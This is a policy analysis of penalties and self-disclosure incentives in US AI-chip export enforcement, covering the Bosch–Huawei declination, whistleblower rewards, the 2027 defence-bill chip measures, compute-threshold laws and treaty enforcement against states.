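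A report counts as voluntary only if the Justice Department did not already know of the misconduct, the company had no existing duty to disclose it to the department, and it was not about to be exposed. The company must also report reasonably promptly. Telling only BIS generally does not count, so a company that suspects a crime should tell both agencies. Cleary Gottlieb's *National Security Division Stakes Claim as the Front Door* notes that the National Security Division wants to hear about export crimes directly.

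Under the 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a company's cooperation includes handing over the facts about everyone involved, "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". The policy also expects the company to discipline those who failed to supervise the offenders. These supervisors can include an executive who ignored smuggling but committed no crime.

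Aggravating circumstances include serious harm, misconduct throughout the company and earlier offences. The 2025 policy counted an earlier offence only if it was both similar and less than five years old, while the 2026 policy requires only one of these conditions. Super Micro's 2006 guilty plea over exports to Iran could therefore now count against it. However, the company could hardly qualify for the first path anyway, because prosecutors already knew of the alleged smuggling.

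The policy does not specify when an export crime is too serious for a declination. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, found that past cases offer little guidance, because the National Security Division reached only four public resolutions under its own policy in a decade. In two of them, the organisation was closer to a victim. Employees had deceived the biochemicals company MilliporeSigma and a space research association, and neither organisation made any unlawful gain. The other two involved ordinary commercial sales to countries such as Iran, but the division did not explain how it weighed their seriousness.

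### BIS's terms

The upper limit of a company's base penalty is halved only if the company reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before any US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and opened an inquiry. Under BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure* rule, the company should send a short notice as soon as it discovers a significant violation, and then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of exports. Senior management must authorise the disclosure, so an employee who contacts BIS independently earns the company no credit.

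A company can report minor paperwork errors in quarterly batches, and BIS generally answers within 60 days with a warning or no action.

Disclosure does not prevent BIS from referring a case to prosecutors. It also restricts what the company can do with the goods, because the EAR forbid servicing items that the company knows were exported unlawfully. A server maker that discovers its machines at a front company needs BIS's permission to repair them. To bring them back to the United States, it only has to notify BIS first.

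Since 2023, BIS has also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as an aggravating factor, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy*.

### Bosch's sales to Huawei

In June 2026, the German engineering group Bosch received the National Security Division's first declination under the new policy. Two of its subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and car software without a licence over four years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026). The products were foreign-made and in the EAR's least sensitive category, but they needed a licence because Huawei was on the Entity List and because Bosch or its suppliers had made or tested them with equipment based on American technology.

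The violations began with bad advice. In August 2020, days after BIS tightened the Huawei rule, a compliance employee in Germany told managers at the sensor subsidiary that the rule did not affect products with less than 25 per cent American content. The employee had confused a test of what a product contains with a test of how it is made. Bosch's export-control team in the United States, which was supposed to advise on such questions, consisted mainly of two people, one of whom also worked on customs and tariffs.

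The executive in charge of the subsidiary's finances and operations relied on this advice for years, despite several warnings:

- In September 2020, a supplier wrote that Bosch should assume the rule covered anything the supplier had worked on. Bosch sent an inaccurate reply, the supplier repeated the warning, and the purchasing staff took no further action.
- That same month, a compliance colleague in the United States asked which machines made the sensors. The executive hoped the team could skip the questions, because it was struggling with a chip shortage.
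- In February 2021, the maker of one of those machines asked a Bosch factory to certify that it would not use the machine to make products for Huawei. A compliance employee correctly advised the factory not to sign unless this was true. The executive then sent the factory the old advice, and it signed.
- In June 2023, a prospective supplier cited the rule and Seagate's $300 million penalty. A compliance employee dismissed its position as "internal policy".

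Bosch's computer system had blocked orders from Huawei, but compliance staff repeatedly released them on the strength of the 2020 email.

When Bosch finally discovered the problem, it told both agencies before it had finished its own investigation. It later added 66 people to its compliance staff. The Department of Justice (2026) cited these steps in its letter declining to prosecute, along with the penalty BIS was about to impose.

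Bosch surrendered its profits, but this did not increase the total it paid. The department set the profits at $11,430,098 and credited $7,829,069 of Bosch's payment to BIS against that amount. Bosch had to pay the remaining $3,601,029, which BIS deducted from its penalty. In total Bosch paid $36,184,680, about $24.8 million more than its profits from the sales.

Prosecutors announced no charges against any employee, but they could still charge someone because the declination does not protect individuals. The Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* mentions disciplinary action without identifying who faced it.

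Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales, the maximum base penalty for a disclosed case that is not egregious. Disclosure therefore seems to have helped by lowering that maximum, while cooperation and corrective measures earned no further reduction from BIS. Other companies have paid proportionally less. In 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000, about 3 per cent of the $17.1 million in unlicensed shipments it had disclosed. Its violation came from a data-entry error, whereas Bosch had ignored warnings for four years. A company deciding whether to report cannot easily tell which of the two cases its own will resemble.

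Prosecutors may also have given up little by declining to prosecute. Bosch denied acting wilfully, and without wilfulness there was no export crime. The case partly answers Fagell and colleagues' question, since an ordinary commercial company that had profited from its violations received a declination. It is much weaker evidence of how prosecutors would treat a company that reported a deliberate sale of AI chips to a military laboratory.

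### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose a server maker discovers that it has made an unlawful sale worth $100 million. If it reports the sale, it pays *D*. If it stays silent, it pays *S* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Reporting is cheaper when

*D* < *pS*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/*S*.

The table assumes that BIS charges the upper limit each time and that, as in Bosch's case, surrendered profits count towards the penalty. In the last row, a company that stays silent pays 3.1 times the value of the sale, the same rate as Cadence.

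| What happened | Cost of reporting | Cost if the government finds out first | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of that is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| Honest mistake, but BIS treats the case as egregious because the company hid it | $50 million | $200 million | 25% |
| Deliberate sale by staff, with a declination if the company reports | $100 million | $310 million | 32% |

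If *p* is 12.5 per cent, the rough figure based on Epoch AI's central assumption, silence is cheaper than self-reporting in every row, so a manager who looked only at these figures would keep quiet. But *p* may be higher for a company with many employees and good records, and a company that expects to deal with BIS for decades has other reasons to be honest.

A bigger discount would not solve the problem. If the chance of discovery is 12.5 per cent, BIS would have to charge less than $12.5 million to make it worthwhile for the company to report an honest mistake. A company that had made $20 million on the sale could then report the violation and still keep more than $7.5 million. The government can avoid this only by making discovery more likely or by raising the penalty for failing to report.

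Prosecutors in the AI chip cases have mostly charged the owners and managers of small companies, who have even less reason to report. A declination protects the company but not the people in it, so an owner who smuggled chips and reported it would be giving prosecutors evidence against himself.

### When an employee can report first

Suppose that ten employees know about the server maker's $100 million sale and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling the government. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Including the government's 12.5 per cent chance of finding out on its own brings *p* to about 48 per cent. If a reward doubled each employee's chance of telling the government to 10 per cent, *p* would rise to about 70 per cent, and the company would save money by reporting itself in all three situations.

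The company also has to report quickly, because it can lose its penalty reduction if an employee reports first. Under the Justice Department's more lenient rule, the company can still qualify for a declination if it reports within a reasonable time, and no more than 120 days, after the whistleblower does. This gives it time to check the employee's allegations.

BIS's disclosure rule contains no such grace period. If the company reports 60 days after the employee, and an agency has already opened an inquiry, the company might avoid prosecution but face a base penalty of up to $100 million instead of $50 million. BIS could adopt the same 120 days, at least when the employee also raised the matter inside the company, so that the company doesn't have to choose between investigating properly and reporting in time.

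### Deferred prosecution, suspended fines and monitors

A deferred prosecution agreement falls between a declination and a conviction. Prosecutors file a charge in court but put it on hold, often for about three years, and drop it if the company meets the agreement's terms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a suspended fine or denial order can similarly take effect if the company breaks the conditions, and the bureau can also require audits by a qualified outsider.

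These arrangements spare workers and customers the effects of a conviction, but the authorities must check whether the company keeps its promises. ZTE falsely reported that it had disciplined its staff. In 2019, the telecoms company Ericsson signed a deferred prosecution agreement over foreign bribery. Prosecutors later found that it had withheld information from them, and in 2023 it agreed to plead guilty and pay another $206 million.

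A monitor is an outsider, usually a lawyer or compliance specialist, who checks the company's conduct and reports to the authorities, as the coordinators at ZTE did. At a server maker, a monitor could pick orders at random, visit the buyers and ask sales staff whether anyone had pressed them to ignore a warning sign. The company pays for this work, and a monitor paid by the hour has little reason to finish quickly.

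There is little evidence on repeat offending. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in 2021 that 10 to 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had entered into one before. That does not show that the agreements fail, because huge companies have more employees who might offend, and nobody knows how often the same companies would have reoffended after a conviction. The GAO found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether such agreements worked. There seems to be no good study comparing similar companies with and without monitors, and one would be hard to do because prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least.

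The 2026 policy rules out monitors for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. This makes reporting more attractive, but it removes a check on whether companies make the changes they promised. An outside audit after a year would cost less than a full monitor and could have caught ZTE's failure to issue reprimands.

BIS's credit for a good compliance programme reduces the problem Arlen identified, that audits can raise a company's expected fines. But the agency's 2024 rule ended a credit for money spent on compliance, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. Ending that credit was probably sensible, because spending is a poor measure of quality. Compliance spending can still be a large part of what a violation costs. If each of Bosch's 66 additional employees costs $100,000 a year, they will cost as much as the BIS penalty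 in about five and a half years.

### Paying whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would have BIS pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. It would also protect them from retaliation by their employers. The press has reported three chip measures in the 2027 defence bill, and this Act is not one of them, so it will probably have to pass Congress another way.

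The Treasury already pays rewards of the same size for tips about money laundering and, since December 2022, sanctions violations. To qualify, a tip must lead to penalties of more than $1 million. An unlicensed chip sale to China breaks export-control law but may not break money-laundering or sanctions law, so an employee who reports one may receive nothing. If the tip also leads to a Treasury or Justice Department penalty under the laws the programme covers, penalties in related cases can count towards the reward.

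The best-known programme is in securities law, where the Securities and Exchange Commission had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, also at 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. For tax offences, the Internal Revenue Service has paid more than $1 billion since 2007 on over $6 billion of recovered tax, though whistleblowers have often waited about a decade to be paid. These totals show that informants supply useful information, but not how much of it investigators would have found anyway.

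Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) provide a better test. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and compared health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, with other industries. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs in other ways too, but the large gap suggests that money matters to people who may lose their careers by speaking up.

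The usual formula for whistleblower rewards may not work well for chip smuggling, because the rewards come out of fines and many smugglers cannot pay them. Under the proposed Act, an employee who reported Bosch could have received between $3.6 million and $10.9 million, while one who reported Hao Global, the shell company in the Houston case, might have received almost nothing. If the reward also covered forfeited property, the $50 million seized in the Houston operation could have brought a whistleblower $5 million to $15 million, which would give someone like a warehouse worker in Malaysia a strong reason to report smuggling.

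Rewards also attract bad tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. BIS has few investigators, so it would need staff to sort the tips before a reward programme did much good. An employee might also let a scheme grow to earn a larger reward. A deadline for reporting, or a smaller reward for those who wait, would limit this.

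### Does leniency let companies off too lightly?

Critics argue that a company can obtain leniency by incriminating junior employees, much as Laufer warned. The company runs the internal investigation, so it can make it look as if a sales representative devised a plan that executives encouraged. The requirement to identify everyone involved is meant to prevent this, but prosecutors may not know whom the company has left out. They can interview the junior employees separately and withdraw the leniency if the company has hidden someone more senior.

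The Bosch case does not fit this criticism well, because BIS's order describes a senior executive's conduct in detail and nobody, junior or senior, has faced charges. It better fits the opposite complaint, that companies pay penalties while individuals go unpunished. When Department of Justice officials announced the 2026 policy, they said it aimed to "hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". If prosecutors found no wilful wrongdoing at Bosch, they had nobody to convict, but then the case is not evidence of whether the policy achieves that aim.

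A related complaint is that companies can treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. Bosch paid only about 0.04 per cent of its annual revenue, but this was more than three times its profit on the sales, so it would have been better off obeying the law. A penalty of half the sale price exceeds the profit of most distributors and server makers, but may not exceed that of a leading chip designer. If a designer keeps $75 million of a $100 million sale after production costs, it could disclose the sale, pay BIS $50 million and still make $25 million. BIS should therefore require companies to give up at least their whole profit, even when prosecutors are not involved.

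The main reply to the critics is that leniency reveals violations the authorities would otherwise miss. Bosch's sensors went from one foreign company to another, so American customs officers could not inspect them. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS reported 30 per cent more disclosures of serious violations and 20 per cent more industry tips about other companies in the year after it changed some of its rules. Earlier, BIS had seen no material change in the total number of disclosures. The increase is encouraging, but BIS was also raising penalties and expanding its controls, and either could have caused it.

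The reply depends on companies believing that disclosure will help them. Exyte disclosed its violations and still paid $1.5 million. The law firm Troutman warns that if the government gets tougher on companies that come forward, more of them may deal with violations internally. *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares GlobalFoundries and the camera maker Teledyne FLIR, which disclosed and paid $1 million or less, with Applied Materials, which did not disclose and paid about $252 million. The contrast exaggerates the benefit of disclosure alone, because Applied's sales were much larger and BIS viewed them far more seriously.

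### More enforcement, less guidance

A company can report a violation only if it recognises one. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, argues that the Commerce Department is putting more weight on enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposes four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. The Bosch case supports part of this argument. Bosch staff in Germany and the United States were confused about the new Huawei rule from the start, and a clear answer from BIS in August 2020 could have prevented four years of violations.

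But the Bosch case also shows the limits of guidance. Several suppliers explained the rule or asked about it, and one of Bosch's compliance employees gave the right advice, but the company had no one with the authority and expertise to overrule the executive. Only the company can make its managers listen, however well BIS trains exporters to read a rule. Guidance also doesn't stop smugglers, who already know they are breaking the law. It does reduce mistakes by honest companies, which leaves investigators more time for dishonest ones.

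Some companies reform before anyone has penalised them. Nvidia announced expanded export-control and national security programmes on 30 November 2026, the same week Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Republicans had already joined Democrats in calling for tighter chip controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The timing suggests that political pressure can produce reform faster than a years-long investigation.

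It does not show that the reform will work. The Justice Department's criteria for a good programme are a fair test: whether compliance staff have enough money and experience, whether they can reach the board without going through sales managers, and whether anyone checks that the controls work. For Nvidia, the strongest evidence would be orders that its compliance staff had stopped against the sales team's wishes.

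The new programme would earn Nvidia limited credit if BIS found violations in its past sales, because BIS mainly considers the programme a company had at the time and treats later changes as remedial measures. No settlement obliges Nvidia to keep the programme, so it could quietly shrink it once Congress loses interest. Bosch, by contrast, hired its extra staff while two agencies were watching.

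## Penalties in newer and proposed rules on compute

Congress can easily extend export-control penalties to rules that track chips by treating a breach of a new rule as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act. Those penalties are harder to apply to limits on training, because there may be no sale to base a fine on and the developer holds most of the evidence. Existing laws that use training compute as a threshold impose fines on companies but not on their employees, and most proposals for stricter limits include little detail on penalties.

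### The chip measures in the 2027 defence bill

The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act all rely on ECRA's existing penalties in their earlier published versions. The negotiated US defence bill for 2027 contains all three, but none was law as of 9 December 2026. The House had passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but both chambers still had to approve the negotiated text. Approval was expected within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

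The Overwatch Act would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). The Commerce Department could not issue blanket approvals, and before licensing less advanced chips it would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or give unauthorised users remote access.

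The House version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, puts the licence requirement in ECRA, so a company or individual who exported without a licence would face the same penalties as now. The new duties fall mainly on officials, and Senator Jim Banks's summary of the measure mentions no penalty for an official who wrongly certifies an export.

The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). BIS's November 2026 rule already requires these licences for large customers, but a later administration could withdraw that rule without asking Congress.

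The Chip Security Act would create duties that continue after a sale. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered for the defence bill in June, would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a regular audit, a signed confirmation from a trusted company that still controls the chips, or software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a remote server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Beijing.

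Commerce could also require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips to report the chips' location and users. The amendment treats any breach as a violation of ECRA, so both companies and individuals could be liable. Civil liability would normally be strict, and a manager who wilfully gave a false location could go to prison.

The size of the civil fine is less clear. Suppose Commerce requires data centres to report chips that stop responding, and an operator fails to report 72 servers worth $280,000 each. If BIS treats this as one violation and does not link it to a sale, the maximum fine is $374,474. The maximum rises to about $27 million if BIS counts each server separately, or about $40 million if it bases the fine on twice the servers' value. An operator that had sold the servers to a smuggler could easily afford the lowest amount. BIS could prevent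 this by making each missing server a separate violation.

Commerce's rule may not include the reporting duty. The March committee version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required the rule to include it, but under the June version the rule "may" include it. Without the duty, an operator whose chips stopped responding might not break any rule until Commerce asked about them.

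Rehman also objects that the audits are "periodic" rather than random, which gives an evader time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, replica servers were allegedly set up for an audit, which suggests this weakness is real.

The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected the March version to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties. The Act could still succeed if tracking discouraged people from diverting chips. The office also estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

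The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. Its main targets are the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The April committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give US officials 240 days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not, the United States would extend its own controls to that country's chipmaking equipment companies.

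Those companies would then need a licence to sell the listed machines to China or to service equipment at advanced Chinese chip plants. Servicing includes remote software updates and training, so an engineer could violate the rules without leaving the Netherlands.

BIS would also have to write to the toolmakers' chief executives to explain the controls and ECRA's penalties. A chief executive who read the letter and then approved a forbidden sale could hardly claim not to have known the law, though the letter would not make a chief executive liable for a subordinate's sale.

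McGuire told Reuters that negotiators had softened the Act, so the final duties are probably narrower. Under the April version, the Act would expire after five years, but cases already begun would continue.

### Laws with a training-compute threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough measure of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be. It can be estimated as

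compute = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

Three laws use a training-compute threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

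| Law | Who owes the duties | Maximum fine | Individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only if the individual is the provider |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | No separate penalty for employees |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No separate penalty for employees |

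The EU fine applies only to intentional or negligent violations, so a provider that made a reasonable mistake has a defence that an exporter usually lacks. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which may cost more than the fine.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion trains a model on 50,000 H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. The total is

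50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶.

The developer reports only the last stage of training, about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and so appears to fall below all three thresholds. It notifies nobody and publishes no safety documents.

The Commission could fine the developer up to €300 million under a 3 per cent ceiling. The same ceiling applies to giving the Commission a false figure in answer to a formal request for information. In California, the developer might owe $2 million for failing to publish a safety framework and a report on the new model. California's SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false compute figure might not count as one. New York could fine the developer another $1 million for a first violation.

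If hiding the compute saved the developer €20 million in delays and compliance costs, $3 million in state fines would not deter it, even if punishment were certain. The EU fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above about 7 per cent. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits might matter more to the developer than the state fines.

None of the three laws would fine the employee who falsified the records, but one who lied to investors or investigators could face charges under general fraud or obstruction laws.

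An earlier American rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, was tougher on individuals. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations under the Defense Production Act, which allows a $10,000 fine and up to a year in prison for wilfully withholding required information. The fine was trivial for a large developer, but the prison term could have worried the executive responsible for the report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had made much use of it.

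### What proposals for stricter limits say about penalties

Proposals to license or cap training runs generally explain how to detect a violation in much more detail than how to punish one.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in 2023 under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. That body would enforce the rules, and people harmed by the models could sue, but the framework did not specify any amounts. The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers to put any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through a federal testing programme before deploying it. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

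*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests that a regulator could impose fines and, under a licensing system, withdraw a developer's licence. It sets no scale for the fines.

Technical proposals mostly leave penalties for others to set. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could use records stored on chips to check what a developer had trained, but sets no penalty for failing the check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers and cut off those that break the rules. Such a cutoff resembles a supplier's refusal to sell, and it has no effect on a developer that owns its data centres.

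The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register even small clusters of advanced chips. Each government would have to stop banned training within its jurisdiction. The draft describes what countries could do to a government that refused, but sets no fines or prison terms for companies or engineers.

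A first draft may reasonably leave out personal penalties, but their absence from a finished law would be a serious gap. A training run can involve hundreds of people, most of whom would not know whether the company had a licence or had reported the right total. ECRA's wilfulness requirement would work well here because it would spare an engineer who maintained the chips in good faith but cover an executive who ordered a run knowing that it was illegal. A regulator could make that executive easier to identify by requiring every licence application to name the person responsible for the run.

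### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches individuals

Treaties normally bind governments rather than people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches people by requiring each member to prohibit individuals and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. Members must enforce the ban through criminal law that also covers their citizens abroad. A chemist therefore cannot avoid prosecution just by moving to a country with weaker laws, although the chemist's own country still has to make an arrest.

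The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves sentences to its member countries. In the United States, a person who makes or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life, and can face the death penalty if someone dies. Smaller offences, such as failing to keep records for inspectors, carry modest fines. An AI treaty could follow the same pattern, with prison for knowingly starting a banned training run and smaller penalties for poor record-keeping.

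Criminal laws that implement arms-control treaties can reach too far. American prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a door handle, a car and a letterbox to hurt a woman who was having an affair with her husband. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A badly drafted ban on AI training could similarly make it an international crime for a student to miscount the compute used in an experiment, which is a good reason to require proof of intent.

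The main weakness is that governments may be slow to pass the laws. In 2003, six years after the Convention took effect, only about a third of its members had legislation covering all the key areas. A similar delay would matter more for compute, because a developer could move a training run to a member country without a working law much faster than a chemical company could move a factory.

The comparison also has limits. A banned chemical agent has few lawful uses, so finding it is strong evidence of a crime. The same AI chips can run a banned training job one week and hospital software the next, so inspectors would have to establish how the chips had been used.

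### Fining a developer that has sold nothing

ECRA bases its largest fines on the value of a sale, but a developer that trains an unlicensed model on its own chips has made no sale. If Congress applied ECRA's penalties unchanged to training limits, the fine for a single violation would be at most $374,474, far less than the cost of electricity for a large training run.

The EU ties the maximum fine to a provider's turnover and sets it at €15 million for providers that earn little. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine developers by the day. At $1 million a day, the fine would reach $100 million after 100 days and keep growing for as long as the developer deployed the model without testing it. A profitable developer might still decide to pay, and the fine would not apply to a model used only internally.

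Lawmakers could instead base the fine on the market price of the compute. The run of 50,000 chips for 100 days took 120 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it was worth $240 million, so a fine of twice that would be $480 million. This approach would preserve ECRA's formula and treat owned and rented chips alike. Like a fine on a sale, such a fine would not deter a developer that expected the model to earn billions, unless the law also took away the model or its profits.

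### When the harm comes before the penalty

The harm from smuggled chips builds over months or years, so the government can often still seize some of them or stop later shipments. Supporters of training limits fear that a dangerous model could cause irreversible harm before anyone knew it existed.

Fines and prison can deter people who expect to be punished, but they deter less when the possible harm is larger than anything the developer could pay. Suppose a training run has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million even if a disaster would certainly bankrupt it. Executives who do not believe in the danger will discount the threat of punishment further.

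Advocates therefore want to act before harm occurs. A licensing requirement lets a regulator refuse a training run and makes training without permission an offence even if nothing goes wrong. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses chips that would run very large jobs only with the consent of several parties. Such chips would make punishment less important, but developers already own millions of chips without this control, and a control built into hardware may have flaws that a determined owner could exploit. Congress has shown little interest in the idea. The June version of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's performance.

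Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that if a developer causes a small accident through conduct that could have led to a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk, while the developer can still pay. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their precautions. But the plan depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe, and on courts sensibly estimating the harm from a disaster that did not occur.

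### Evidence in the developer's hands

An export leaves records with sellers, shippers, banks and customs officers, and investigators can compare them. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre may hold all the detailed records itself. Outsiders can see that it bought the chips and uses a lot of electricity, but this shows only how much training it could have done.

Every penalty deters less when records are missing, because punishment is less likely. Developers would also have a strong reason to destroy their records if the fine for missing records were much lower than the fine for an illegal run. The EU partly avoids this by applying the same 3 per cent ceiling on fines to providers that refuse access or give misleading answers. A licensing law could go further by presuming that chips without records had been used in the illegal run, unless the developer showed otherwise. This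 presumption would suit civil fines on companies better than criminal trials, where it would be unfair to an employee who did not control the records.

Shavit's proposal would create evidence that the developer could not easily alter. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it produced the model. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched. If a banned run used a tenth of the developer's chips, and each of those chips held evidence of it, a sample of 50 would miss the run about 0.5 per cent of the time.

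The method fails if the developer can use chips that inspectors do not know about, so it needs a reliable list of who owns which chips. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep such a list for exported chips but would not require it to. Rehman argues that the list should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The June version of the Act does not apply to chips in the United States, where many of the largest training runs happen, so a treaty would need a wider list.

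Employees are the other source of evidence. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks, but it offers them no financial reward. A reward based on California's fines would be small anyway. Thirty per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which is perhaps less than a senior engineer at a leading developer earns in a year.

### When the evader is a state

Criminal law depends on a government willing to enforce it. A state that secretly ran a banned training project would not prosecute its own engineers, and it could reimburse the company involved for any foreign fine. Even criminal provisions copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention would achieve nothing in that country.

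Syria's case shows how little a treaty body can do by itself. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. In April 2021, member states voted to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the treaty's organisation. The Convention also allows members to recommend collective measures and refer serious cases to the United Nations, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would have the same problem, because the United States and China both have a veto.

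Cutting off a state's access to chips and chipmaking machines is the export sanction most likely to work against it, because other countries can do this without its cooperation. The sanction becomes less effective once the state has stockpiled enough chips or can make its own. The Match Act is partly meant to preserve this leverage by keeping China dependent on foreign machines. However, a country already under strict controls has less to lose by breaking a treaty, so the threat would work better if treaty members could also offer access to chips as a reward for compliance.

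Scher and colleagues would allow responses that escalate from trade restrictions and financial sanctions to, in extreme cases, sabotage or military attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states may deter one another without a treaty, because each could sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead through AI.

These threats could influence a government that no court can reach, although a nuclear-armed state might reasonably doubt that anyone would attack it. An attack based on a mistaken estimate of training compute could start a war over a lawful data centre. A treaty that relied on force would therefore need much stronger evidence than a regulator needs for a civil fine, and the suspected country would have good reason to withhold that evidence.
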